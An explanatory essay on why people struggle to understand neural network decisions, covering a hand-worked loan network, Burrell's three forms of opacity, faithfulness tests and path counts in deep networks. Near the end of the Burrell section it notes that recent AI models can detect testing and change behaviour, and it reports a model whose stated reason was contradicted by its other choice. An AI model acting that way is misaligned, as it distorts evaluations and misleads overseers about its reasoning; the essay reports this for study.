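# Why people struggle to understand neural network decisions: mathematical computation and human interpretation

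## What does a neural network compute when it decides, and what would explain it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers by multiplying, adding and applying a simple cut-off, many times over. Such networks recognize faces, score loan applications, translate text and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows. Anyone who has the finished file can read every number in it, but people who ask why a network reached a particular decision rarely get an answer they can use. People explain decisions with a few reasons in familiar concepts, while the file contains only arithmetic. Jenna Burrell described this mismatch in 2016.

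The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and a negative weight pushes the sum down. One very common function, max(0, x), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI for policymakers, the first layers of an image network might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

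A training program sets the network's weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then repeats this with the next example, and the largest models train on billions or trillions of examples.

A language model runs its whole calculation once for each token it writes. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through the model's layers. Most current models are transformers, which use an "attention" step to give more influence to the parts of the text most relevant to the current token. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, usually with some randomness, adds it to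 the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A 300-token reply therefore involves 300 decisions, each using the earlier ones as part of its input.

### A loan decision worked by hand

Suppose a lender uses a network with two inputs, income and debt, and two hidden neurons, A and B. The weights are invented, and small enough to follow:

A = max(0, income − debt)

B = max(0, 2 × debt − income)

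score = 2A − B

A positive score means approval. An applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, say in tens of thousands of dollars. Then A is 3 − 2 = 1, B is 4 − 3 = 1, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the lender approves the loan.

The score also splits into paths. Each path runs from an input, through one neuron in each layer, to the output. Two inputs and two neurons make four paths, and each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way.

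| Path | Income 3, debt 2 | Income 5, debt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| income → A → score | 3 × 1 × 2 = +6 | 5 × 1 × 2 = +10 |
| debt → A → score | 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4 | 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4 |
| income → B → score | 3 × (−1) × (−1) = +3 | 0 (B is off) |
| debt → B → score | 2 × 2 × (−1) = −4 | 0 (B is off) |
| Total score | +1 | +6 |

This is no trick of the example. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each max(0, x) neuron as a gate that is either on or off, and show that the output of a fully connected network of such neurons is exactly this kind of sum, in which a path counts only if every gate along it is on. (The number of paths grows very quickly as layers pile up.)

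In the right-hand column, income rises to 5. Neuron B now computes 4 − 5 = −1, which the cut-off turns into zero, so the two paths that run through B, out of four in total, contribute nothing. Which paths are active therefore depends on the input. The applicant's debt is 2 in both columns, but the paths that start from debt add up to −8 in the first and −4 in the second. In this network, how much a debt of 2 counts against an applicant depends on the applicant's income.

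### Three things "explaining the decision" can mean

Someone could answer "why did the network approve this loan?" by repeating the arithmetic. For the loan network, that answer covers everything that happened between input and output, and anyone can check it by hand. But it gives no reason for the decision. "Minus four, because two times minus one times two is minus four" is not a ground for lending money, and a rejected applicant given such a sum would not know what to dispute. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that a printout of all a network's weights and activations is technically an explanation drawn from the real decision process, but add that for all but the most trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. The loan problem is about as trivial as possible, and the arithmetic still doesn't provide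 a reason.

Another way to explain the decision is to identify the parts of the network that caused it. Researchers can test this by switching off one neuron at a time, which they call ablation. Switching off neuron A changes the score to −1, a refusal, while switching off B changes it to 2, still an approval. So A produced the approval and B worked against it, which was not obvious from the path table. But this causal information is meaningful to a lender only because A's formula happens to read as "income left over after debt", and trained neurons don't come with such descriptions.

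Naming parts also means choosing what to leave out. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) work through a two-input network in which, for the same input, one path favours the positive class and another opposes it. They propose explaining the classification by the favourable path alone, which they consider more consistent. Applied to the loan, their selection would keep neuron A and drop B, giving a tidy explanation that omits the fact that B counted against the decision.

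Most people want a reason in human concepts. The loan network has one, but finding it takes some algebra. When income is between the debt and twice the debt, both neurons are on and the score is 3 × income − 4 × debt, which is positive when income is more than four thirds of the debt. When income is below the debt, A is off and the network always refuses. When income is at least twice the debt, B is off and it always approves. The network therefore approves whenever income exceeds debt by more than a third. This rule isn't written in the weights, so someone who knew what income and debt are had to work it out. That was possible because the network is tiny and its inputs already had names.

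Even then, a borrower might ask "why a third?", and nothing in the finished network would answer the question. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used the attributes it was given from explanations of how the training data and background knowledge produced the model. They found that researchers at the time had largely overlooked the second kind.

Much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable seems to come from people expecting different kinds of explanation. Some researchers are content with a list of the inputs that mattered, which existing methods can produce, while others want to know how those inputs led to the output and don't think these methods explain that. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling some models interpretable and others not without defining the word. Lipton also pointed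 out that people readily explain their own actions, though these explanations are unlikely to reveal how their brains work. If an explanation had to reproduce the underlying computation, no human decision so far would count as explained.

### Faithful, plausible, and the prediction test

The network can refuse an applicant whose income exceeds their debt. For example, it refuses someone with income 5 and debt 4, because A is 1, B is 3, and the score is −1. If a loan officer tells another applicant, "You were approved because your income exceeds your debt," the explanation sounds right and matches what neuron A computes, but the refused applicant's income also exceeds their debt.

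*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

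They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it won't match the model on every input, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". The officer's reason, for example, fails only for applicants whose income exceeds their debt by no more than a third, which would be one applicant in eight if incomes and debts were spread evenly over the same range. Whether that is good enough depends on what the explanation is for and which applicants it gets wrong.

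For a network too large for algebra, the usual proposal is to measure this by testing whether the explanation helps a person predict what the model will do. Researchers now often call this property simulatability, but Lipton, who made it one of several notions of transparency, used the word for a stricter requirement that a person be able to take the input and all the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan network passes, as would other compact networks, but a sufficiently deep decision tree would fail, which is why Lipton refused to call any family of models interpretable by nature. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the word in Lipton's sense. The looser test comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), where it is called "forward simulation" and a person sees an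 input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The predictions must concern new inputs, because many explanations reveal the output they explain, as one beginning "Approved because..." does. The experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used this precaution.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the idea into a number. They take an observer's accuracy at predicting the model on related inputs, with and without the explanation, and compute

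(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A value of 1 means the explanation removed every error, and 0 means it removed none. On the evenly spread loan applicants, an observer with no explanation does best by always guessing "refused", which is right for five in eight. The officer's reason raises that to seven in eight, which removes two thirds of the errors and so scores two thirds. The exact rule, income more than a third above debt, scores 1.

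Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models' explanations of their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. Other language models made the predictions. The explanations improved these predictions, scoring between 0.11 and 0.37, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong ones. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

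Failing the prediction test counts against an explanation, but it is less clear what passing shows. A second lender might use a network with no hidden neurons that computes 3 × income − 4 × debt and approves exactly the same applicants as the first lender's network. The rule "income more than a third above debt" predicts both networks perfectly. Predicting outputs therefore can't distinguish the two networks, even though a statement about neuron B can be true of the first and is meaningless for the second.

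Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested several kinds of explanation on three small language models that answered questions about a passage, again using a language model to predict the answers. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When another model rewrote the selected evidence in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. The step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering helped most, raising exact predictions by 18 to 24 points. But the reasoning of one model, Llama, also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama's own. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the question rather than about Llama. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness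 tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs on the same input.

Interpretability also depends on who is predicting the output. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as interpretable to a particular user when that user and the function reach the same results from the same inputs. Checking every input is impractical except in very small cases, since even 100 black-or-white pixels can form about 10^30 different images. In practice, researchers test a sample of inputs on a sample of people.

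Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did so with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether one stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. Highlighting was meant to mark that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new curves. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, so they knew the true explanation and could control exactly how wrong the highlighting was.

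With entirely correct highlighting, participants averaged 69 percent, where guessing would give 50. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 16 of 20 right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule when asked. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have known more than they could put into words, since a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to describe. Still, most people could not predict well even when the part that mattered was correctly highlighted, and some who predicted well could not give the reason. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, predictions were right 52.5 percent of the time, and 37 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

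## What did Burrell mean by a mismatch between machine and human reasoning?

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) about programs that classify people and messages, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit-scoring systems. Burrell calls such a program opaque when the people who receive its decisions rarely have any concrete idea how or why it reached them, and may not know what information it used. Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity because each calls for a different remedy.

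One cause is deliberate secrecy. A company may hide how its program works so that competitors can't copy it and spammers can't learn to get around it. It may also want to avoid regulation or conceal discrimination. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who keeps the details confidential. Another cause is technical illiteracy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so publishing a program doesn't help most people understand it, and the remedy is education.

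Burrell's third form of opacity comes from a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Optimization here means training, and high-dimensionality means the result depends on many inputs at once. Semantic interpretation is what people do when they read a message for its meaning. This form of opacity would remain even if every company published everything and everyone could read code.

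The three forms of opacity are easy to confuse because they often occur together and lead to the same complaint, that nobody can say how the program decided. A bank that refuses someone a loan may keep its network secret. If it published the network, the applicant probably couldn't read the file, and an engineer who could read it would find only weights, with no stated reason for the refusal. Someone who thinks secrecy is the whole problem will expect publication to solve it.

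The opposite mistake is to assume that a system is too complex to understand when its developer is keeping it secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Rost, anyone with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access, but its developer protects the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but still allowed judges to consult the scores, provided that they came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence. Disclosing the method would make COMPAS much easier to assess. *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) warns that organizations can exploit the confusion by blaming the complexity of their systems for things they have chosen to hide.

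### The digit recognizer

Burrell illustrates the mismatch with two small programs. The first is a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each image is an 8-by-8 grid of pixels, so the network takes in 64 brightness values. These feed 25 hidden neurons (Burrell calls them nodes), which feed ten outputs, one for each digit.

Every hidden neuron has 64 incoming weights, one per pixel, which can be drawn as an 8-by-8 picture. The shade of each square shows whether ink at that spot raises or lowers the neuron's sum, and how strongly. The network is unusually easy to inspect because the pictures for all 25 neurons fit on part of a page.

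A person asked to describe the digits might mention the horizontal bar at the top of a 7, the closed oval of a 0 or the diagonal of a 2. The network does not divide the task this way. Burrell found that the pictures are patchworks of light and dark squares with no apparent pattern, although the network that uses them can recognize digits.

Training the network a second time on the same images gives a different set of 25 pictures. Training begins with random weights, and the final weights depend partly on those starting values. Anyone who had worked out what the seventh neuron did in the first network would have to start over with the second.

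Burrell explains that training rewards only correct answers. When a computer builds its own way of classifying things, "it does so without regard for human comprehension". Because the computer builds its own method, people can use machine learning for applications they can't program by hand. Burrell cites Andrew Ng, whose online course introduced many programmers to the field, on such applications. If someone could write down adequate rules for recognizing an 8, there would be less need for a network that learns its own.

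### The spam filter

The second program is a spam filter that works on words. It has a list of 1,899 words, each with a weight. Many entries are stems, such as "remov", which covers "remove", "removed" and "removing". The filter adds up the weights of the listed words that appear in an email, ignoring their order, and classifies the email as spam if the total is high enough.

The highest weights are about 0.5 for "our" and above 0.4 for "click" and "remov". "Nigeria" has a weight of −0.001861, which is surprising because one of the best-known kinds of spam is the Nigerian scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. The negative weight makes "Nigeria" very slight evidence that an email is legitimate, and the weight for "our" is about 270 times as large in magnitude.

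Burrell had earlier studied young people in Ghana's internet cafés, including some who ran scams. She tried the filter on a scam email, and it classified the email as spam. When she removed the references to money and the word "please", the total fell and the filter let the email through.

The two small edits that changed the filter's verdict would probably not have changed a human reader's. People recognize such an email by its genre: a stranger with an implausible fortune, an appeal to trust, and a request to reply in confidence. A message can be recognizably a scam without the word "please". The filter has no representation of the stranger's story or of what the sender wants. It had initially reached the same verdict as the reader by adding numbers.

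The filter has one weight for "pleas" and others for words about money, but nothing that represents a request or politeness. Anyone who explains the experiment by saying "the filter caught the email because it was a polite request for money" is adding those ideas themselves. Burrell concluded that by asking and answering "why", she had imposed a human interpretation on a process of statistical optimization.

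Burrell made a similar criticism of Gmail, which had begun to show one-line reasons for putting a message in the spam folder, such as its similarity to other messages the filters had caught. She thought a reason like this, or a list of the ten "spammiest" words in an email, gave incomplete understanding at best and false reassurance at worst.

One objection to explaining a decision with a short list of words is that many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. Suppose "our" and "click" together add a little under 1 to an email's score, and sixty other words add 0.02 each. Those sixty words add 1.2 in total, more than "our" and "click" do, but none of them would stand out in an explanation. Leaving them out may be harmless for some emails but hide most of the reason for the score in others.

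### What depth has to do with it

The spam filter has no hidden layers, so depth can't be what makes it hard to understand. Like the second lender's network, it computes a single weighted sum. The lender's sum reduced to a short rule because it had only two inputs. A person can still do the filter's sum, but with 1,899 inputs it doesn't reduce to a short rule.

In other ways the filter is very transparent. If eighty of its words appear in an email, a person can check the decision with eighty additions, which is few enough to do by hand and so passes Lipton's strict test. Each word contributes the same amount in every email where it appears, whereas in the first lender's network the effect of a debt depended on income. Burrell could predict the exact effect of deleting "please" by subtracting its weight.

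The filter is therefore opaque only in a limited sense. Anyone with the list of weights can learn what it computed and which words caused the result, but the list doesn't give them a reason of the kind a reader would give. So even a program that isn't deep can calculate a result without providing such a reason. But the filter is of little help in understanding deep networks, where the effect of one input depends on many others and even the causes are hard to trace.

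One can also find more sense in the filter than Burrell did. "Click", "our" and "remov" are words one would expect at the bottom of an advertisement, where recipients can click a link to be removed from a mailing list. Someone familiar with such emails could reasonably say that the filter has learned some of the vocabulary of bulk advertising. That is a human interpretation, but anyone can test its predictions on new emails. The filter seems to have learned more about this kind of spam than about the kind Burrell tested.

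The weights need careful reading, even in a model this simple. Lo describes a model that predicts condominium prices from features such as location and number of rooms. Engineers commonly add a penalty during training that keeps the weights small, so that the model works better on new cases. Changing the strength of this penalty can change whether location or number of rooms has the larger weight. A similar problem arises when words tend to appear together. If "Nigeria" usually appears with other words that already push the total up, training may give it a low weight even if the word is associated with spam.

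### Do strange-looking weights rule out a better description?

The digit recognizer does have a hidden layer, but the evidence for a mismatch there is 25 pictures and the judgment that they look like nothing in particular. If a person sees no pattern in the weights, that shows only that one way of looking at them failed. Another way of looking at them, or of training the network, might reveal a pattern.

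Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, point out that if the neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same outputs. Two networks can therefore look different neuron by neuron only because the same neurons are in a different order. To see how much difference remains after matching the neurons, Li and colleagues trained four image networks from different random starts. The networks were about equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent.

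The researchers paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations rose and fell most closely with its own across thousands of images. Some pairs had correlations close to 1, but for other neurons the best match reached only about 0.3. Groups of neurons matched somewhat better, since they often covered the same range of patterns even when no single neuron in one group matched a neuron in the other. For example, one network might use six neurons to distinguish faces where another uses five. In the same way, Burrell's two runs could have learned much the same things about digits but divided them differently among 25 neurons.

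A later study, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018), was less encouraging. It compared groups of neurons in networks that differed only in their starting weights, using a mathematical definition of when two groups match. The same layers in different networks were less similar than researchers had generally expected. How much two networks share seems to depend on how similarity is measured, and neither study examined Burrell's small recognizer.

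Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They trained networks on a standard collection of handwritten digits, but replaced the usual neuron with one that computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. Because these neurons have no cut-off function, the researchers could work out from the weights alone how every pair of inputs affects the score for a given digit. They then used eigendecomposition, a standard technique, to split this table of effects into patterns ordered by influence, and drew each pattern as an image.

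For the digit 5, the two most influential patterns in favour detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part of the digit. These closely resemble the bars that Burrell looked for and did not find. The top patterns were also stable across training runs, with a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent.

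Pearce and colleagues might well have seen patchworks too if they had drawn the neurons one at a time, because the strokes appeared only after they combined the weights of the whole layer. But they had to change the network to do this, and their method does not work on ordinary neurons with a cut-off. Some of the patterns that counted against a 5 were also hard to interpret. Without precautions against memorizing the training examples, the patterns were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits.

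Readability can also depend on how a network scores its answers. In the usual arrangement, the last layer computes weighted sums, and training can always reduce the error a little more by making the weights larger. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, instead treat the weights for each class as a point and measure its distance d from the input. The probability of class i is then

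(1/dᵢⁿ) / (the sum of 1/dⱼⁿ over all classes j),

where n is a number chosen in advance. The nearest class gets the highest probability, so training pulls each set of weights toward a typical member of its class. On handwritten digits, this produced weights that people could recognize as digits, and the accuracy was the same as with the usual method, about 92.5 percent. The strange appearance of ordinary weights is therefore not always the price of accuracy. This digit network had no hidden layer, however, so it doesn't tell us what Burrell's 25 hidden neurons would have looked like under the same treatment.

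The other half of Burrell's argument, that rules in human terms work badly, has better support. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write the weights of a digit recognizer directly, without seeing any images or running any code. Astra designed it much as a person might. The first layer detected strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second compared the results with several hand-drawn versions of each digit.

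Astra's three networks, based on a reasonable list of parts, got 55.7, 47.2 and 46.0 percent of the test images right, while a network of the same size trained on 60,000 images got 96.7 percent. Astra's networks recognized most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra had only one attempt and no way to test its design, so a more patient designer could probably do better.

Goworek and colleagues also tried a method that anyone can understand. They averaged all the training images of each digit and assigned each new image to the average it resembled most, which classified 82 percent of images correctly. Most handwritten digits seem to be classifiable by a rule that takes one sentence to state, so the case for a mismatch depends on the images that the trained network gets right and the simple rule gets wrong. Even for those images, the result concerns rules that could replace the network,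 and doesn't rule out a good description of what the network itself has learned. Researchers have since looked for recognizable concepts in the neurons of much larger networks.

Burrell acknowledges that human character recognition is opaque too. Someone who explains seeing an 8 by saying "two loops, one above the other" has described the digit, but probably not how their brain recognized it. The digit example therefore compares how a network works with how a person would explain their answer, and nobody knows how different the network's process is from the person's. How much the opacity of human judgment should excuse opacity in machines is a separate question, which matters most where decisions need justifying.

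### Remedies that do not depend on "why"

Burrell thought such programs could be governed despite the third form of opacity. Her suggestions include keeping machine learning out of certain critical decisions and using simpler models, for instance by removing inputs that have little effect on the result. A spam filter that checks for thirty words would be easier to explain than one that checks for 1,899, though it would presumably miss more spam.

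Burrell also suggests testing a program's results without trying to answer "why". To look for discrimination, a tester can compare how often the program refuses similar people from different groups. The tester doesn't need to see or understand the weights. The two lenders described earlier approve the same applicants by different calculations, so both would pass or both would fail, which is the right result for someone worried about unequal treatment.

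Outcome tests are less useful to someone disputing one decision. A lender could treat every group equally and still refuse a person because of a mistaken figure in their file, and the group averages would not reveal the error. Burrell expected no single method to be enough. She proposed combining audits of how programs behave, more open alternatives, public education and better awareness among programmers. She also wanted to hear from the people the programs affect, who may notice exclusions that experts miss.

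### How later writers used the idea

Later writers often call the third form "cognitive mismatch". Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, credits the idea to Burrell and applies it to medicine, as part of an argument that AI is more likely to damage trust and communication between doctors and patients than to improve them. Lo also uses the term, but sees an advantage in the mismatch. If a company's own engineers can't interpret their model, they know little more about its reasoning than outsiders do, which Lo takes as a reason to have outsiders audit the data and training process.

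In Burrell's account, the difficulty depends as much on how programs learn as on the limits of the human mind, although the added word "cognitive" can suggest that only the latter matter. The experiments with digits suggest that changing the training can narrow the gap. The difficulty also depends on what someone wants to know. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know everything relevant about it. What counts as relevant varies. An engineer who wants to know which words led the spam filter to flag an email can find out completely, while a user who wants to know what was suspicious about the email may learn almost nothing from the same numbers.

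Some writers have divided the third form further. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the difficulty of understanding a finished model from the difficulty of understanding how training produced it. Burrell's spam filter mostly illustrates the first difficulty, and her two training runs mostly illustrate the second. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds "update opacity", which occurs when a new version of a model gives a different answer to the same input and even experts can't explain why. A doctor might get different recommendations for a patient on Monday and Tuesday, though nothing about the patient has changed.

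*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Burrell's examples can support, describing any system based on neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle. The loan network worked by hand is a counterexample, since its whole behaviour reduces to one rule, but a toy digit recognizer can't show whether large networks are opaque in principle.

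*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) proposes a "representation mismatch" for language models. It argues that all human tools for thinking, including language and logic, use separate concepts with definite relations between them, and so must leave out part of any continuous reality. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why a reader can't get a satisfying reason from the spam filter, whose inputs are separate words and whose output is one of two labels. In that case, the number of words and the lack of any representation of the sender's purpose seem to matter more than the difference between discrete and continuous.

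The most serious challenge to Burrell's remedies comes from systems that didn't exist in 2016. Rost builds on her distinctions to describe forms of opacity that disclosure cannot remove, including one in which a system behaves in ways that distort its own evaluation. Recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A spam filter gives the same email the same score whether or not it is being tested, so testers can judge it by its outcomes without knowing why it produced them. If a model behaves differently under test, testers again need to know something about how it reaches its answers.

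## Why can nobody follow a decision through a deep network step by step?

The most direct way to find out how a network reached an answer is to follow its arithmetic from input to output, as the four-row table did for the loan network. A larger network needs a longer table. In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so the number of paths is the product of the layer widths, counting the inputs and outputs as layers. Each weight connects only two neighbouring layers, so Burrell's digit recognizer has 64 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 1,850 weights, but these form 64 × 25 × 10 = 16,000 paths. At ten seconds a path, someone could check the whole table in about 44 hours.

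With ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, the recognizer would have about 9 million weights, which is small by current standards, and 64 × 1,000^10 × 10 = 6.4 × 10^32 paths. An eleventh hidden layer would add a million weights and multiply the number of paths by a thousand. If the cut-offs turn off half the neurons in every hidden layer for a particular image, only one path in 1,024 is active, but that still leaves about 6 × 10^29. A machine that examined a billion billion of these every second would need about 20,000 years to get through them all.

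*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) counts the paths in several well-known image networks. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters (mostly weights) and 2.24 × 10^53 paths, while ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and 2.64 × 10^136 paths. VGG-16, an older design with fewer layers, has more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but only 5.89 × 10^54 paths. The number of paths depends much more on how many layers a network has and how they connect than on how many parameters it has.

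### Why the computer never lists the paths

A laptop can run the ten-layer network in a fraction of a second because the program calculates one layer at a time. In the loan network, the paths from income and debt through neuron A both end with a multiplication by 2. That multiplication appears twice in the path table, once for each path. The lender's program calculates A's value first, gets 1, and multiplies it by 2 only once.

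That saves almost no work in a network with two hidden neurons, but the saving grows with every layer. In the ten-layer network, 6.4 × 10^28 paths lead from the inputs to any single neuron in the last hidden layer. The program replaces all of them with one number, the neuron's activation, which takes 1,000 multiplications and some additions to compute. Across the whole network, the program does about one multiplication per weight, so 9 million weights need about 9 million multiplications.

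Chris Olah's essay *Calculus on Computational Graphs* explains that training depends on the same kind of factoring, since adding up the paths one by one would soon become impossible. Lebeurrier and colleagues also used this method to count the paths, by setting every parameter to 1, so that each path contributed 1, and running the network once. If every weight and input in the loan network is 1, then A and B are both 2 and the score is 4, which is the number of paths.

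A person who asks which route mattered can't use this shortcut, because it works by merging the routes. Once the program has computed A = 1, a person can't tell from that number whether it came from 3 − 2 or from 10 − 9. A program could find the largest path with similar bookkeeping, by keeping only the strongest route into each neuron. But the largest path may be a poor guide to the result. In the first loan decision, it contributed +6 to a score of +1, and the other three paths together subtracted 5. With 10^29 active paths, even the largest million might account for almost none of the total.

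The paths in networks of this type can always be grouped by the input they start from. As long as the same neurons stay on, all the paths from one input add up to a single coefficient, such as the 3 or the −4 in the loan network's 3 × income − 4 × debt. The ten-layer recognizer would have 64 coefficients for each digit, one per pixel, and a program can calculate them quickly. They show how much each pixel counted, but not the steps in between. They can also change when a neuron switches on or off. For the applicant with an income of 5, neuron B is off and the coefficients are 2 and −2.

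### Routes that change with the text

The transformers behind chatbots have two further features that multiply the routes. One is the skip connection, which adds the input of a block (a layer or a short stack of layers) to its output, so information can pass through the block or around it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) expands the equations for image networks with skip connections. Each block doubles the number of routes, so n blocks give 2^n. One network in the paper had 54 blocks and therefore about 1.8 × 10^16 routes, before counting the separate neurons inside each block.

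In a transformer, the skip connections create a running total that passes through the whole model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back in. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, this means any component can influence any later one. Someone tracing a neuron in layer 30 can't just look at layer 29, because the relevant contribution may have come from layer 2 and stayed in the total.

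The other feature is attention, which moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer has several units called heads. To process a token, a head scores that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. The weights that produce the scores are fixed, but the shares change with the text. In the loan network, the input could only switch a route on or off, but in a transformer it also sets how strong the routes between tokens are, so a map of the routes for one sentence may be wrong for the next.

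Heads can also work in succession. For example, Elhage and colleagues suggest that a head that finds the previous clause could combine with one that finds a subject, and together they would attend to the subject of the previous clause. They call such combinations virtual attention heads. As layers are added, the number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of possible pairs grows with its square, and the number of triples with its cube. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) counts the routes that use one head in every layer. With H heads in each of L layers, there are H^L such routes, or about 10^48 for a model with 32 heads in each of 32 layers.

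### How long the arithmetic would take by hand

A person could repeat the computer's calculations, which don't require listing paths, but doing so by hand would be very slow. For the ten-layer recognizer, 9 million multiplications at one per second would take more than 100 days without sleep. A language model with 27 billion parameters, medium-sized by current standards, performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. That is about 54 billion operations per token, which would take a person about 1,700 years at the same rate. A 300-token reply would take more than 500,000 years, not counting the prompt.

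Dividing the sums perfectly among a million clerks would shorten the work to 15 hours per token. Each clerk would know the results of 54,000 operations, and the last one would announce the next token, but none of them would know why the model had produced it. To explain it, someone would have to see how the parts of the calculation fit together, and people can consider only a few parts at once.

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. People can hold about three or four items in it, according to earlier research summarized in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026). An item can be a chunk, which is several things a person has learned to treat as one. Someone who knows the agency, for example, can remember the letters CIA as one chunk instead of three. Researchers still disagree about what causes the limit. *Adaptive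 chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes one theory in which memory has about four slots, and another in which any number of items share a limited resource and each becomes less precise as more are added. On either theory, nobody can keep thousands of separate activations clearly in mind.

Pencil and paper get around the limit on storage, but people also struggle to reason about many interacting variables at once. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. The effect of debt in the loan network is a two-way interaction. According to the University of Queensland (2005), the participants were 30 academics, who had to complete written descriptions to match a set of bar graphs. They could see the graphs throughout, so they didn't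 have to memorize the data. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance.

Halford and colleagues chose problems that are hard to break into smaller ones, but people can understand far more complicated things when they can break them up. Someone who calls neuron A "income left over after debt" has turned two inputs and two weights into one chunk. A person could understand a large network in the same way if its numbers formed such chunks. How hard this would be depends partly on how many neurons a prediction needs.

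### How many neurons does one token need?

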